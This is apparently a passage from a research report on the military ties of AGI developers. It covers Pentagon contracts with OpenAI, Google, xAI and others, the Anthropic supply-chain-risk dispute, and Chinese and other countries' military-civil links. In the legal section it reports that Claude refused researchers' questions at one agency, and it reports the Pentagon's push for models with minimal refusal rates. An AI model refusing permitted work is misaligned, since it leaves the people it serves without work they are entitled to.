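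The public also had little information about how anyone would test the prototypes. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran Project Maven during the protest at Google, told DefenseScoop that the department should at least have said it would work with each company to understand its testing. As the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, he had discussed testing in public without revealing anything sensitive.

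The awards were part of a wider increase in government buying. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, found 489 federal AI contracts between January 2022 and September 2023, and 1,743 between then and March 2026. The monthly rate more than doubled. The counts cover the whole federal government and all kinds of AI, so very few would have been with an AGI developer.

### What the contract records contain

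*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 8 September 2026) gives the fullest account of the 2025 agreements. The news site sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted.

The papers describe a closer relationship than the usual one between a software company and its customer. All four companies agreed to comment on the department's AI strategy and to brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. The department could in turn give them test data, briefings on military operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Google was to report on the AI tactics of America's adversaries. Engineers and policy staff from all four would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis.

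The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own forthcoming models so that new capabilities would not surprise the department. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She argued that the companies' forecasts had so far offered little evidence and favoured speculative dangers that suited them, and that the public needed independent assessments. The conflict is real, but only the developer knows much about an unreleased model. The department could ask for the forecasts and also have someone else check them.

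All four contracts include a passage more directly about research, in which the Pentagon said it hoped the exchange would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This goes beyond buying a finished product, because the military's feedback on one model could affect the next, but it does not let the military decide what the next model should be.

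Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the reference to autonomous systems cast doubt on the companies' promises about autonomous weapons. The term "autonomous systems" is too broad to settle whether she is right, because it covers both drones that choose their own targets and drones that only find their own way home.

A later version of OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, extended the work to classified networks. OpenAI would place engineers inside the military to help staff use its system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The government blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may have one.

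In the most disputed clause, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline a request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the clause in an amended version of the contract. Both sides signed a separate document on 6 February that appears to accept that version. OpenAI says that the clause came from an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it. The government's lawyer confirmed that the text was final, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

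It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause. OpenAI accepts that the department asked for it. Even the request is informative, because the department's dispute with Anthropic also centred on how readily a model refuses.

### The dispute with Anthropic

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was one of the few AI models that the US military could use in classified settings. The military used it there mostly through Maven Smart System, software from the defence contractor Palantir that grew out of the project Google had left. It reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader.

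Anthropic would extend the arrangement only if Claude was not used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes" with no exceptions. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the company to drop both conditions, and it refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had gaps and that mass surveillance could be lawful, for example, if it relied on data sold by companies, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

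On 27 February Hegseth said he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The administration also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement for classified networks that day. The United States attacked Iran that weekend. Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk* cites media reports that the military used Claude in the attack despite the ban.

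Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. No American company had received this designation before, and the department had reserved it for suppliers from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei. The designation requires defence contractors to certify that they do not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Amodei maintained that the law did not restrict their use of Claude in other work, and Microsoft said it would keep offering Anthropic's technology to customers other than the Pentagon.

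Hegseth had relied on two laws, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

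The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intentions. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had no hostile motive. It held that the 2018 act did not require one and that Hegseth's finding only had to be reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. A refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought the act, like the first law, was meant for malicious suppliers.

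*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, is more critical of the evidence. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use, and Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. The court still considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every AI developer trains its own models, and most can update them, so this part of the reasoning could apply to almost any supplier that also limits how customers use its products, such as OpenAI, which says it forbids the same two uses.

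The department began replacing Claude without waiting for the courts. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work, including all the work on Maven, had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

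On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are not many to predict from. At the start of December, the designation under the 2018 act was still in force and no ruling on the request was known.

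Michael had repeated the department's case on CNBC on 20 November, and Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out managing battles and developing weapons, and that most of the department's suppliers develop weapons. He argued that if they could not use Claude for their work, it was a supply chain risk. Officials have also argued that no supplier should be able to interfere in the chain of command by limiting lawful uses.

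Anthropic replies that its two exceptions are narrow and have never affected a mission. Its request for a rehearing argues that the court stretched a law about hostile foreign suppliers to cover any government contractor, and that the department gave the company no proper hearing before acting. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has tested.

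The two sides are partly describing different restrictions. Managing battles and developing weapons are much wider categories than fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms for ordinary customers restrict weapons work, and Michael may have had those in mind.

The department has good reason not to depend on a model that might refuse an order in wartime. That justifies buying from another company, as the department did, but it didn't need the designation to do so. The designation also bars other companies from using Claude in their defence work, even if they accept Anthropic's terms. The military's continued use of Claude in the war with Iran makes it harder to argue that the model was an urgent danger.

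The department may still use Anthropic's models for some purposes. Asked on CNBC whether it was using Claude, Michael said it was not using it for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which leaves other uses open. In May he had described Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, as a separate national security matter for the whole government.

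### The agreements of 1 May 2026

On 1 May the department announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Other reports give eight. *Oracle Joins Growing List Of AI Firms Supporting Pentagon National Security Work* (News Anarchist, 2026), a weak source, reports that the department added Oracle after the first announcement, which would explain why both numbers appeared on the same day.

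Five of the eight companies (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX) have named AGI or superintelligence as an aim, or belong to organisations that have. The other three are better known as suppliers. Amazon Web Services and Oracle rent out computing power, and Nvidia designs chips.

Some of the companies are hard to classify. Microsoft supplies both cloud services and models. A person familiar with Nvidia's agreement told the Los Angeles Times that it covers the company's Nemotron models but not its chips (*Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, 2026). Amazon has a research group with AGI in its name, so under a broader definition it would be the sixth developer on the list.

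The announcement also grouped together companies with very different commitments. Some had active contracts, while others had only agreed to sign one. OpenAI said its entry was the agreement it had made earlier in the year. Amazon and Microsoft had long handled classified work, and it was not clear what was new for them. Reflection, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

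Michael said the department chose the companies because it wanted several suppliers after its experience with Anthropic. He said it also wanted American models that others can download and modify, since Chinese companies were releasing many such models of their own. This second aim explains why the department included Nvidia and Reflection.

The agreements allow "lawful operational use", wording close to what Anthropic had refused. The Decoder presumes that the other seven companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but Michael told CNBC that the limits were negotiable and that the companies had different views on them. A source told Newsmax that at least one agreement calls for human oversight when AI systems act with some autonomy on a mission (*Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems*, 2026).

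OpenAI says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions, which makes the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic harder to explain by Anthropic's conditions alone. Legal experts doubt that such limits mean much unless the contract states them as explicit exceptions, and Amodei called the agreement "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo. If these critics are right, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits because they would rarely restrict it. Otherwise, it gave OpenAI roughly what it had denied Anthropic. Too little of the contracts is public to tell which explanation is correct.

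Hundreds of Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that week to refuse classified work, saying they could not know how the military would use their systems. Google had given up the Maven contract in 2018 after thousands of employees signed a letter about it, but this time it signed the agreement for classified work.

### GenAI.mil

The models on classified networks are separate from those that most military staff can use. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model available. The department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). It had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute ended that plan.

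More than three million people are eligible to use GenAI.mil. The department approved all three models for sensitive but unclassified information. It expects staff to use its version of ChatGPT for documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms.

Accounts differ on how useful GenAI.mil is. The department says the site has cut many tasks "from months to days", but has offered little evidence. One official told Vincent that he won't see staff about a piece of work until they have run it through AI at least once. Another said Claude, which he pays for at home, did in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems. He complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to his email or let him build agents. In July, a task force had trained sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents, so what people can do probably depends on where they work.

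The site matters less to the question of who is building AGI than its size suggests, because a Pentagon clerk who summarises a memo with Gemini is a customer of an AGI developer, just as a clerk at an insurance company would be.

### Grades for the American developers

The table grades the six American organisations on the earlier roster of declared AGI developers, plus Google DeepMind, which the roster lists as British, and Anthropic, which is not on the roster. It counts only ties that involve AI models, so it excludes the headsets Microsoft and Meta have developed for soldiers.

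| Organisation | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | Prototypes under the 2025 award; models and engineers for classified work |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | Google's 2025 award for prototypes; Gemini on GenAI.mil |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 4 | Prototypes under the 2025 award; Grok on Maven and GenAI.mil |
| Anthropic | 4 until March 2026, now unclear | Prototypes under the 2025 award; Claude in operations |
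| Microsoft | 3 | AI and cloud services on classified networks |
| Reflection AI | 3, if it delivers | Agreement of May 2026, made before it had released a model |
| Meta | 2 | Llama open to US defence agencies and contractors |
| Safe Superintelligence | None known | None |

The four grade 4 entries depend on the prototype agreements, in which the department paid for military applications. This meets the definition of a system built to order. The underlying models are the general products that the companies sell to everyone, or versions of them. If only the underlying models were graded, OpenAI, Google and xAI would get a 3, because the military uses the models on classified networks.

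Google DeepMind's grade also shows how the boundary between the laboratory and its parent company has changed. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues could reasonably disregard Google's defence contracts, but now the contracts are for Gemini, the laboratory's main product.

Meta's grade may be too low. Anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers, so a contractor could put it on a classified network without Meta's involvement. Safe Superintelligence's lack of a military tie is unsurprising because the company has no product to sell.

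In GCRI's second survey, most of the known ties were at small university projects, and most were grade 1. No organisation in the table above has a grade 1 tie. OpenAI and DeepMind had no known ties in 2020 but now have ties of the highest grade.

The known ties have therefore moved to the largest developers, although armed forces may still fund universities. The table also exaggerates how common such ties are because it covers prominent companies, which are the most likely to have something the Pentagon wants to buy.

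### Buying a general model and directing AGI research

A military that uses general-purpose AI has some influence on the companies that make it, as any large customer does. To direct AGI research, though, the military would have to choose research goals, pay to train new general models, or control what happens to the results.

The full $200 million available under a 2025 award would barely pay for one of the largest training runs, and OpenAI's initial $2 million would not come close. The companies do not depend on this money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an account of the dispute in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The most it could receive under its 2025 award was about a quarter of 1 per cent of that sum. This helps explain how Anthropic could refuse the department's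 terms, though the designation threatened far more of its business than the contract was worth.

The clauses on refining models and on refusal rates come closest to government direction, but both concern how a model behaves in military use. They could still affect civilian versions if a company found it cheaper to train one model for everyone. OpenAI also supplies models to the American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, to speed up scientific research. Here too, the government is using a general model, through the Department of Energy.

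The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Defense Department to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee is supposed to forecast the development of advanced AI, including AGI, and propose policies for adopting it and limiting its risks. It has no laboratory and no authority over the companies' research. Its first report to Congress is due in early 2027.

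The department's budget request for fiscal 2026 also did not single out AGI. It included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. A classified programme could exist without appearing in these documents, but that seems less likely given that the department has been paying to put commercial models on its most sensitive networks and that one of its officials was still doing his work faster at home in September.

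## AGI developers outside the United States and their military ties

GCRI's second survey found five AGI projects led from China, two of them with military ties, but its team searched in English. In 2022 a study based on Chinese sources listed 29 organisations, and researchers have since collected thousands of Chinese military contracts for AI. Arms makers, universities and drone companies stand out among the suppliers in those contracts. The evidence of military ties is weaker for China's best-known AGI companies, and much of it consists of US government accusations that the companies deny.

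### What a search in Chinese found

In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) used the Chinese-language skills of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to identify who in China was working towards general AI. They chose organisations by professional standing, achievements, published research and declared aims, relying on Chinese websites they judged trustworthy. They then began a larger database, adding speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, staff of brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors found through keyword searches of Chinese academic journals.

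The study lists ten organisations for each of the three routes it considered: mainstream machine learning, AI inspired by the brain, and brain-computer interfaces (with chips that imitate neurons). The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences is on two of the lists, which leaves 29 organisations. About 12 are in Beijing, seven in Shanghai and four in Guangdong province, with the rest in Hangzhou, Tianjin, Hefei, Suzhou and Jinzhou. Hannas and colleagues did not claim the lists were complete.

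Four of GCRI's five Chinese projects have a counterpart among the 29, all except He4o, the project on GitHub. Baidu and Tencent are listed by name, the Institute of Automation houses the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, and the leader of the China Brain Project also directs one of the listed brain-science centres.

Not all of the other organisations on the CSET lists are AGI projects that GCRI overlooked. Several are laboratories for brain imaging or reading brain signals, which GCRI would probably have excluded as basic science or medicine. By the study's descriptions, about eight of the 29 had said they were trying to build general or "strong" AI: Alibaba, Baidu, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), Horizon Robotics, Huawei, the Institute of Automation and Tencent. Some of these statements came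 after GCRI had collected its data. Huawei signed its first agreement on a general AI platform in May 2021, and Alibaba's research academy said the next month that it wanted to build the world's leading AGI model.

Not every omission was due to a language barrier. Horizon Robotics, a Beijing company that makes chips for cars, opened a "General AI Lab" in Silicon Valley in 2018. Its job postings said in English that its mission was to build AGI.

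Hannas and colleagues also tested their method on a project that Baum had dropped, an "artificial brain" programme at Xiamen University that was led by the AGI researcher Hugo de Garis and ended in 2011. Searching in Chinese a decade later, they found a new AI institute at the university, a professor who called one technical problem the "key to AGI", and 93 papers written jointly with people at Tencent. They concluded that the university was probably returning to AGI research, though they admitted they had not found a "hot" programme. Much of their evidence was work on computer vision and pattern recognition, which they class as precursors of AGI but which hundreds of universities do without any interest in AGI.

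The CSET team reported that its second test failed. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone in the city of Wuhan announced plans for a general AI platform. The team missed the news at the time, although it followed Chinese AI closely. It had also missed that one school at Wuhan University ranked second in China for AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020, with 1,249. Even when specialists search in the right language, their counts are therefore lower bounds.

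### What "general AI" means in Chinese

The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally "general (or general-purpose) artificial intelligence". Because "general" modifies "artificial intelligence" as a whole rather than just "intelligence", the term can mean either AGI or AI that is useful for many purposes. After reading hundreds of Chinese documents, Hannas and colleagues took it to mean the search for more broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above the level of human intelligence.

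In 2017 a national laboratory led by Baidu announced that it would "build a research platform for general AI", which could mean a platform for research on AGI or one that many kinds of researcher could use. Statements from Alibaba and Huawei are clearer. The head of an Alibaba laboratory said he wanted to bring its largest model close to human level on the way to general AI. Huawei's investment plan called for general AI by 2030 and artificial superintelligence after that.

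GCRI's definition was also broad, so the ambiguity affects its count less than it might seem. It is a bigger problem when people cite Chinese plans as proof that China is racing to build a machine as capable as a person.

CSET later tried to establish whether Chinese developers meant what they said. Its *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined scientific papers published in Chinese and English between 2018 and 2022. Most were about routine applications, but enough concerned precursors of AGI for CSET to call China's claims "genuine". The papers show that Chinese researchers were doing relevant work, but they are weaker evidence of the researchers' goals, since the same techniques have narrower uses. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, found that leading state-funded institutes were also exploring alternatives to large models, such as placing AI systems in physical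 or simulated surroundings. A count of only language-model companies would miss this work.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants AGI too. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. Among other evidence, the foundation cites Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. His statement is good evidence of Alibaba's ambitions, but he also has a commercial reason to make it, because Alibaba sells cloud computing.

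### How military-civil fusion works

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology and research between civilian bodies and the armed forces. President Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007. An earlier policy, from 1978, had mainly encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Under Xi Jinping, the government also wants civilian companies and universities to supply the People's Liberation Army (PLA), partly to make China's inefficient arms industry compete.

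The most visible part of the policy is procurement. A PLA body publishes a request, companies and universities bid, and a notice names the winner. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related work from 2023 and 2024. The number for May to December was about a fifth higher in 2024 than in 2023. They used language models to find and sort the notices, and checked a sample by hand.

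Most contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations, and the team looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts. State-owned companies won fewer contracts, but their average value was more than four times as high.

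The best-known private supplier was iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, including one for processing and translating speech. It used to belong to iFlytek, a large speech-recognition company, whose executives reportedly still own it. The other private companies that McFaul and colleagues describe mostly make drones, simulators or data-analysis software, and none is among the Chinese AGI developers listed earlier. Only five of the 338 suppliers are headquartered in Zhejiang, an AI centre and the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek. This hints that Alibaba and DeepSeek openly sell little to the PLA, but they could still be among the five, or among the many bodies that won a single contract.

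Universities also won some of the contracts. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence because of their close links to the arms industry. Together they won 114 contracts. Among ordinary universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates false targets to test the AI in drones.

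Some research bodies include both military and civilian institutions from the start. The city of Beijing set up the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in 2018 to bring together local universities, the PLA Academy of Military Science and others. Tianjin University developed a chip for reading brain signals with China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company.

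This evidence doesn't show that every civilian organisation in China works for the PLA. Companies choose whether to bid for public contracts, and state-owned firms still have protection from competition for major weapons. The contract data can prove that an organisation has a military tie, but they can't rule one out because they omit classified work and most notices from early 2023.

The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* summarises an analysis of the PLA's public requests for AI. The requests covered drone swarms, ship tracking, cyber defence, deepfakes and help with decisions. Like the Pentagon, the PLA is buying military applications, and nothing in the summary suggests that it was paying anyone to build AGI.

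### What an American listing proves

The US government keeps several lists of Chinese companies that it considers a security risk. One is the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", which section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires. Companies on it are barred from defence contracts. The list grew from about 130 entities to 188 in June 2026, when the Pentagon added companies including Alibaba and Baidu, according to AP's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding Chinese military* (2026). Tencent was already on the list.

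The list's name suggests a closer military tie than the law requires. A company can qualify as a contributor to military-civil fusion if it is affiliated with the industry ministry, receives government support under a military-industrial plan, or is located in a special enterprise zone. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that this edition was the first to give a reason for each entry and stay in effect, after the Pentagon withdrew a version it had published in February.

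The reasons for designation vary. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) links Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, and the drone company JOUAV directly to the PLA. For Alibaba and Baidu, it cites an indirect affiliation with the commission that supervises state-owned companies and an affiliation with the industry ministry, but mentions no link to the PLA. The industry ministry supervises the Seven Sons but also regulates China's whole technology sector, so any large internet company there would normally deal with it.

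Alibaba sued the Pentagon in June, and the case revealed more of the Pentagon's evidence. Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026) describes the public record as mostly news reports. The most relevant item is a former joint venture with Norinco, a state-owned arms maker. The venture uses China's Beidou satellites to provide precise positioning for cars, drones and phones. Alibaba gave up its 50 per cent share in 2018, though its executives allegedly still control a large stake.

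Other items concern Alibaba's censorship tools, its data centres with the state-owned operator China Mobile and its seat on a government committee for AI standards. These show that the Chinese state has a good deal of influence over Alibaba, but not that Alibaba works for the armed forces.

More serious accusations have not come with public evidence. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the claim, and Alibaba rejected it.

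Alibaba told the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* that it was neither a military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). It says its services are for retail, logistics and business customers. Baidu called the accusations "entirely baseless" in a statement carried by Space War, a defence news site. When the Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025, the company said the listing was clearly a mistake and that it was not a military supplier.

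Alibaba won a limited ruling on 26 October. Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* reports that a judge stopped the government from denying contracts to companies that share lobbyists with Alibaba. Alibaba remained on the blacklist, and its main case continued.

The US Commerce Department has a separate Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations on it. The department added Zhipu in January 2025, saying that the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, saying that the academy developed large models for defence purposes. Both organisations said the decisions had no factual basis. The department's stated reasons are closer to a claim of military work than the Pentagon's reasons for listing Alibaba. An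 export authority can reasonably act on secret intelligence, but outsiders who want to count military ties can't check the evidence because the department did not publish it.

### When an army downloads a model

DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers let anyone download their models. The PLA can therefore use a model without a contract with its developer, or even the developer's knowledge.

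DeepSeek is the hardest developer to classify. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that more than 150 procurement records from the PLA and its suppliers mentioned it. Reuters could not verify that DeepSeek had helped willingly, and the company did not respond. Reuters later found a dozen 2025 PLA tenders that named DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco has advertised a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's model.

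The tenders show that the PLA wants to use DeepSeek's models. A contractor could meet such a request by downloading a model and installing it on military computers. Showing a tie with DeepSeek itself would require evidence of a contract, a payment or help from its engineers.

The PLA's use of DeepSeek's downloadable models is not enough by itself to make DeepSeek a supplier to the Chinese armed forces. The same standard has to apply to Meta. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA Academy of Military Science, published a paper on ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built from a version of Llama. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its terms, and nobody concluded that Meta was a military supplier. GCRI treated the air force student's use of HTM the same way.

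### The Chinese developers under the survey's rules

The table applies the 2020 coding rules to the seven Chinese organisations on the earlier roster and to five others that have named general AI as a goal. A company's denial of military ties does not justify a "no" if a government disputes it.

| Developer | Main evidence of a military tie | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Five AI contracts with the PLA, 2023 to 2024 | Yes |
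| Huawei | Joint research with military personnel, reported in 2019 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Pentagon listing; former joint venture with an arms maker | Unspecified |
| Baidu | Pentagon listing | Unspecified |
| Tencent | Pentagon listing | Unspecified |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Export-control listing | Unspecified |
| Zhipu | Export-control listing | Unspecified |
| DeepSeek | A US official's accusation; PLA tenders that name its models | Unspecified |
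| BIGAI | Military contracts at a partner university | Unspecified |
| ByteDance | None known | Unspecified |
| MiniMax | None known | Unspecified |
| Moonshot AI | None known | Unspecified |

The Institute of Automation has the best-documented military tie. Its PLA contracts included algorithms for processing audio and recognising magnetic anomalies, which McFaul and colleagues think would help with advanced sensing. The military commissioned this work, so it would be grade 4 on the scale used earlier. The contracts are much stronger evidence of a military tie than GCRI had in 2020 for the institute's brain-inspired research centre, but they concern the whole institute and not necessarily its general AI researchers.

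Huawei's classification as having military ties is based on research papers. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had worked with members of the PLA on at least ten research projects over a decade, some of them involving AI. Huawei replied that it had no research partnerships with PLA institutions and was not aware of employees publishing papers as individuals. The papers would probably be enough to count as a military tie under GCRI's rules.

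BIGAI has an indirect link to the PLA because it works with Tsinghua University, which has won PLA contracts. Many other organisations, including foreign ones, also work with Tsinghua. GCRI did not count indirect links, and counting them would give almost every large research institute in China a military tie.

Only two of the 12 developers clearly have military ties under the survey's rules, so the rules do not classify nearly every Chinese developer as military. A more thorough search might change several classifications. GCRI could count a single joint paper as a tie, and large companies such as Tencent publish so much with universities that some of their papers probably have a military co-author. Young companies such as Moonshot publish less, so a search of their papers would be less likely to find a tie.

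The Pentagon's broader test would add Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Counting every company the Chinese state can pressure as a military company would add all the rest, but it would no longer distinguish iFlytek Digital, which sells to the PLA, from a company that has never dealt with the PLA. A legal power to demand a company's help also isn't evidence that the armed forces have used that power.

Under the same rules, American developers are far more likely to count as having military ties. Of the eight organisations graded in the account of the Pentagon's suppliers, only Safe Superintelligence has no known military tie. If dealing with a ministry or sitting on an official committee counted as a military tie, most large American technology companies would have one even without a defence contract.

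Part of this difference comes from disclosure. The Pentagon announces its awards and American companies often publicise them, whereas a Chinese company that admits to military work risks losing foreign customers and suppliers. Hidden ties are therefore more likely in China. But American officials have reasons to say that Chinese competitors have military ties, so their accusations alone are not enough to establish one.

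### Other countries

Few developers outside the United States have both a stated AGI goal and a military tie. The cases below are prominent ones, and none was found by searching procurement records in the local language, so the lack of a known tie is weak evidence that a developer has none.

The French company Mistral has clear military ties but no declared AGI goal. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the armed services, and public research bodies such as the aerospace laboratory ONERA, access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. In 2025, Mistral had formed a partnership with Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones. The ministry's agreement would be at least grade 2, but Mistral's chief executive rejects the idea of AGI, so the company might not be on GCRI's list.

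Google DeepMind is the main AGI developer in the United Kingdom, and its known military ties come from its parent company. In September 2025 the British defence ministry announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for cloud services. The contract is not evidence that DeepMind does research for the British armed forces.

In Israel's best-known case, the *Guardian* and its Israeli partners reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had built a large language model from intercepted Arabic conversations. The unit wanted the model for surveillance and had not declared any interest in AGI. The case shows that an army can build a language model itself, but GCRI's rule on deep learning would have left this one out.

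Two Japanese companies are borderline cases. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, has said that his company exists to bring about artificial superintelligence, but SoftBank mostly invests in other developers and has no known tie of this kind to Japan's armed forces. Sakana AI, whose AGI goal is debatable, won a prize in 2025 in a competition run by American and Japanese defence agencies, which would be a grade 1 tie at most.

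In South Korea, Samsung announced an AGI Computing Lab in 2024 to design chips for future AI systems. LG AI Research produced more notable models in 2025 than any other South Korean developer. It presents its Exaone models as expert AI for industry and has not made AGI a central aim. Neither Samsung nor LG AI Research is known to have a contract to supply AI models to the South Korean armed forces.

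Russia's 2019 national AI strategy calls for basic research to help create universal or "strong" AI. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, builds the GigaChat models and has taken an interest in AGI. The United States sanctioned Sberbank after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but it did so because Sberbank is a state bank, and no contract to supply GigaChat to the Russian armed forces is publicly known. Wartime secrecy makes this lack of evidence even less informative in Russia than in other countries.

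The leading developers in the Gulf are close to their governments. The chairman of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. In 2021 G42 formed a joint venture with Rafael, an Israeli state-owned arms maker, to sell AI and data analysis. The government-backed Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a newer company. Unlike OpenAI and DeepSeek, none of the three has made AGI its defining aim.

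### Whether military-linked AGI work is concentrated in one country

GCRI's second survey found that seven of the nine AGI projects with known military ties were American. Under the same coding rules, nine of the prominent developers in 2026 also have known military ties. Six are American, two are Chinese and one, Google DeepMind, is led from London. Documented ties now involve some of the largest AGI developers in the world.

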